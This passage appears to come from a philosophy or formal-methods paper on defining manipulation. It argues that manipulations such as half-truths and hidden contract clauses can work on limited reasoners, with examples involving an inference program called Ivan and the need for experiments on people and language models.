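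A manipulation that works on an ideal reasoner can fail on a limited one, so it is wrong to reply that ideal reasoners are always the hardest to fool. A half-truth, for example, works only if the target draws the intended conclusion, which a limited reasoner may not do. Other manipulations work only on limited reasoners. A contract whose clauses have a hidden consequence misleads only people who miss it, so proving that nobody can manipulate an ideal customer would not show that a real one is safe.

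The definitions do not require agents to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Ivan draws only the inferences listed in its database, so an auditor can represent a buyer who knows every clause of a contract but has no rule that connects them. Fazio and colleagues also allow belief sets that omit some of their consequences. "The seller deliberately gets the buyer to buy and hides this" means the same for such a buyer as for one who draws every inference.

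The drawback is that someone has to find out which inferences the target actually draws. For a program like Ivan, this means reading a list, but for people and language models it requires experiments. The causal definitions have the same problem, because the optimal behaviour they assume is also an idealisation.
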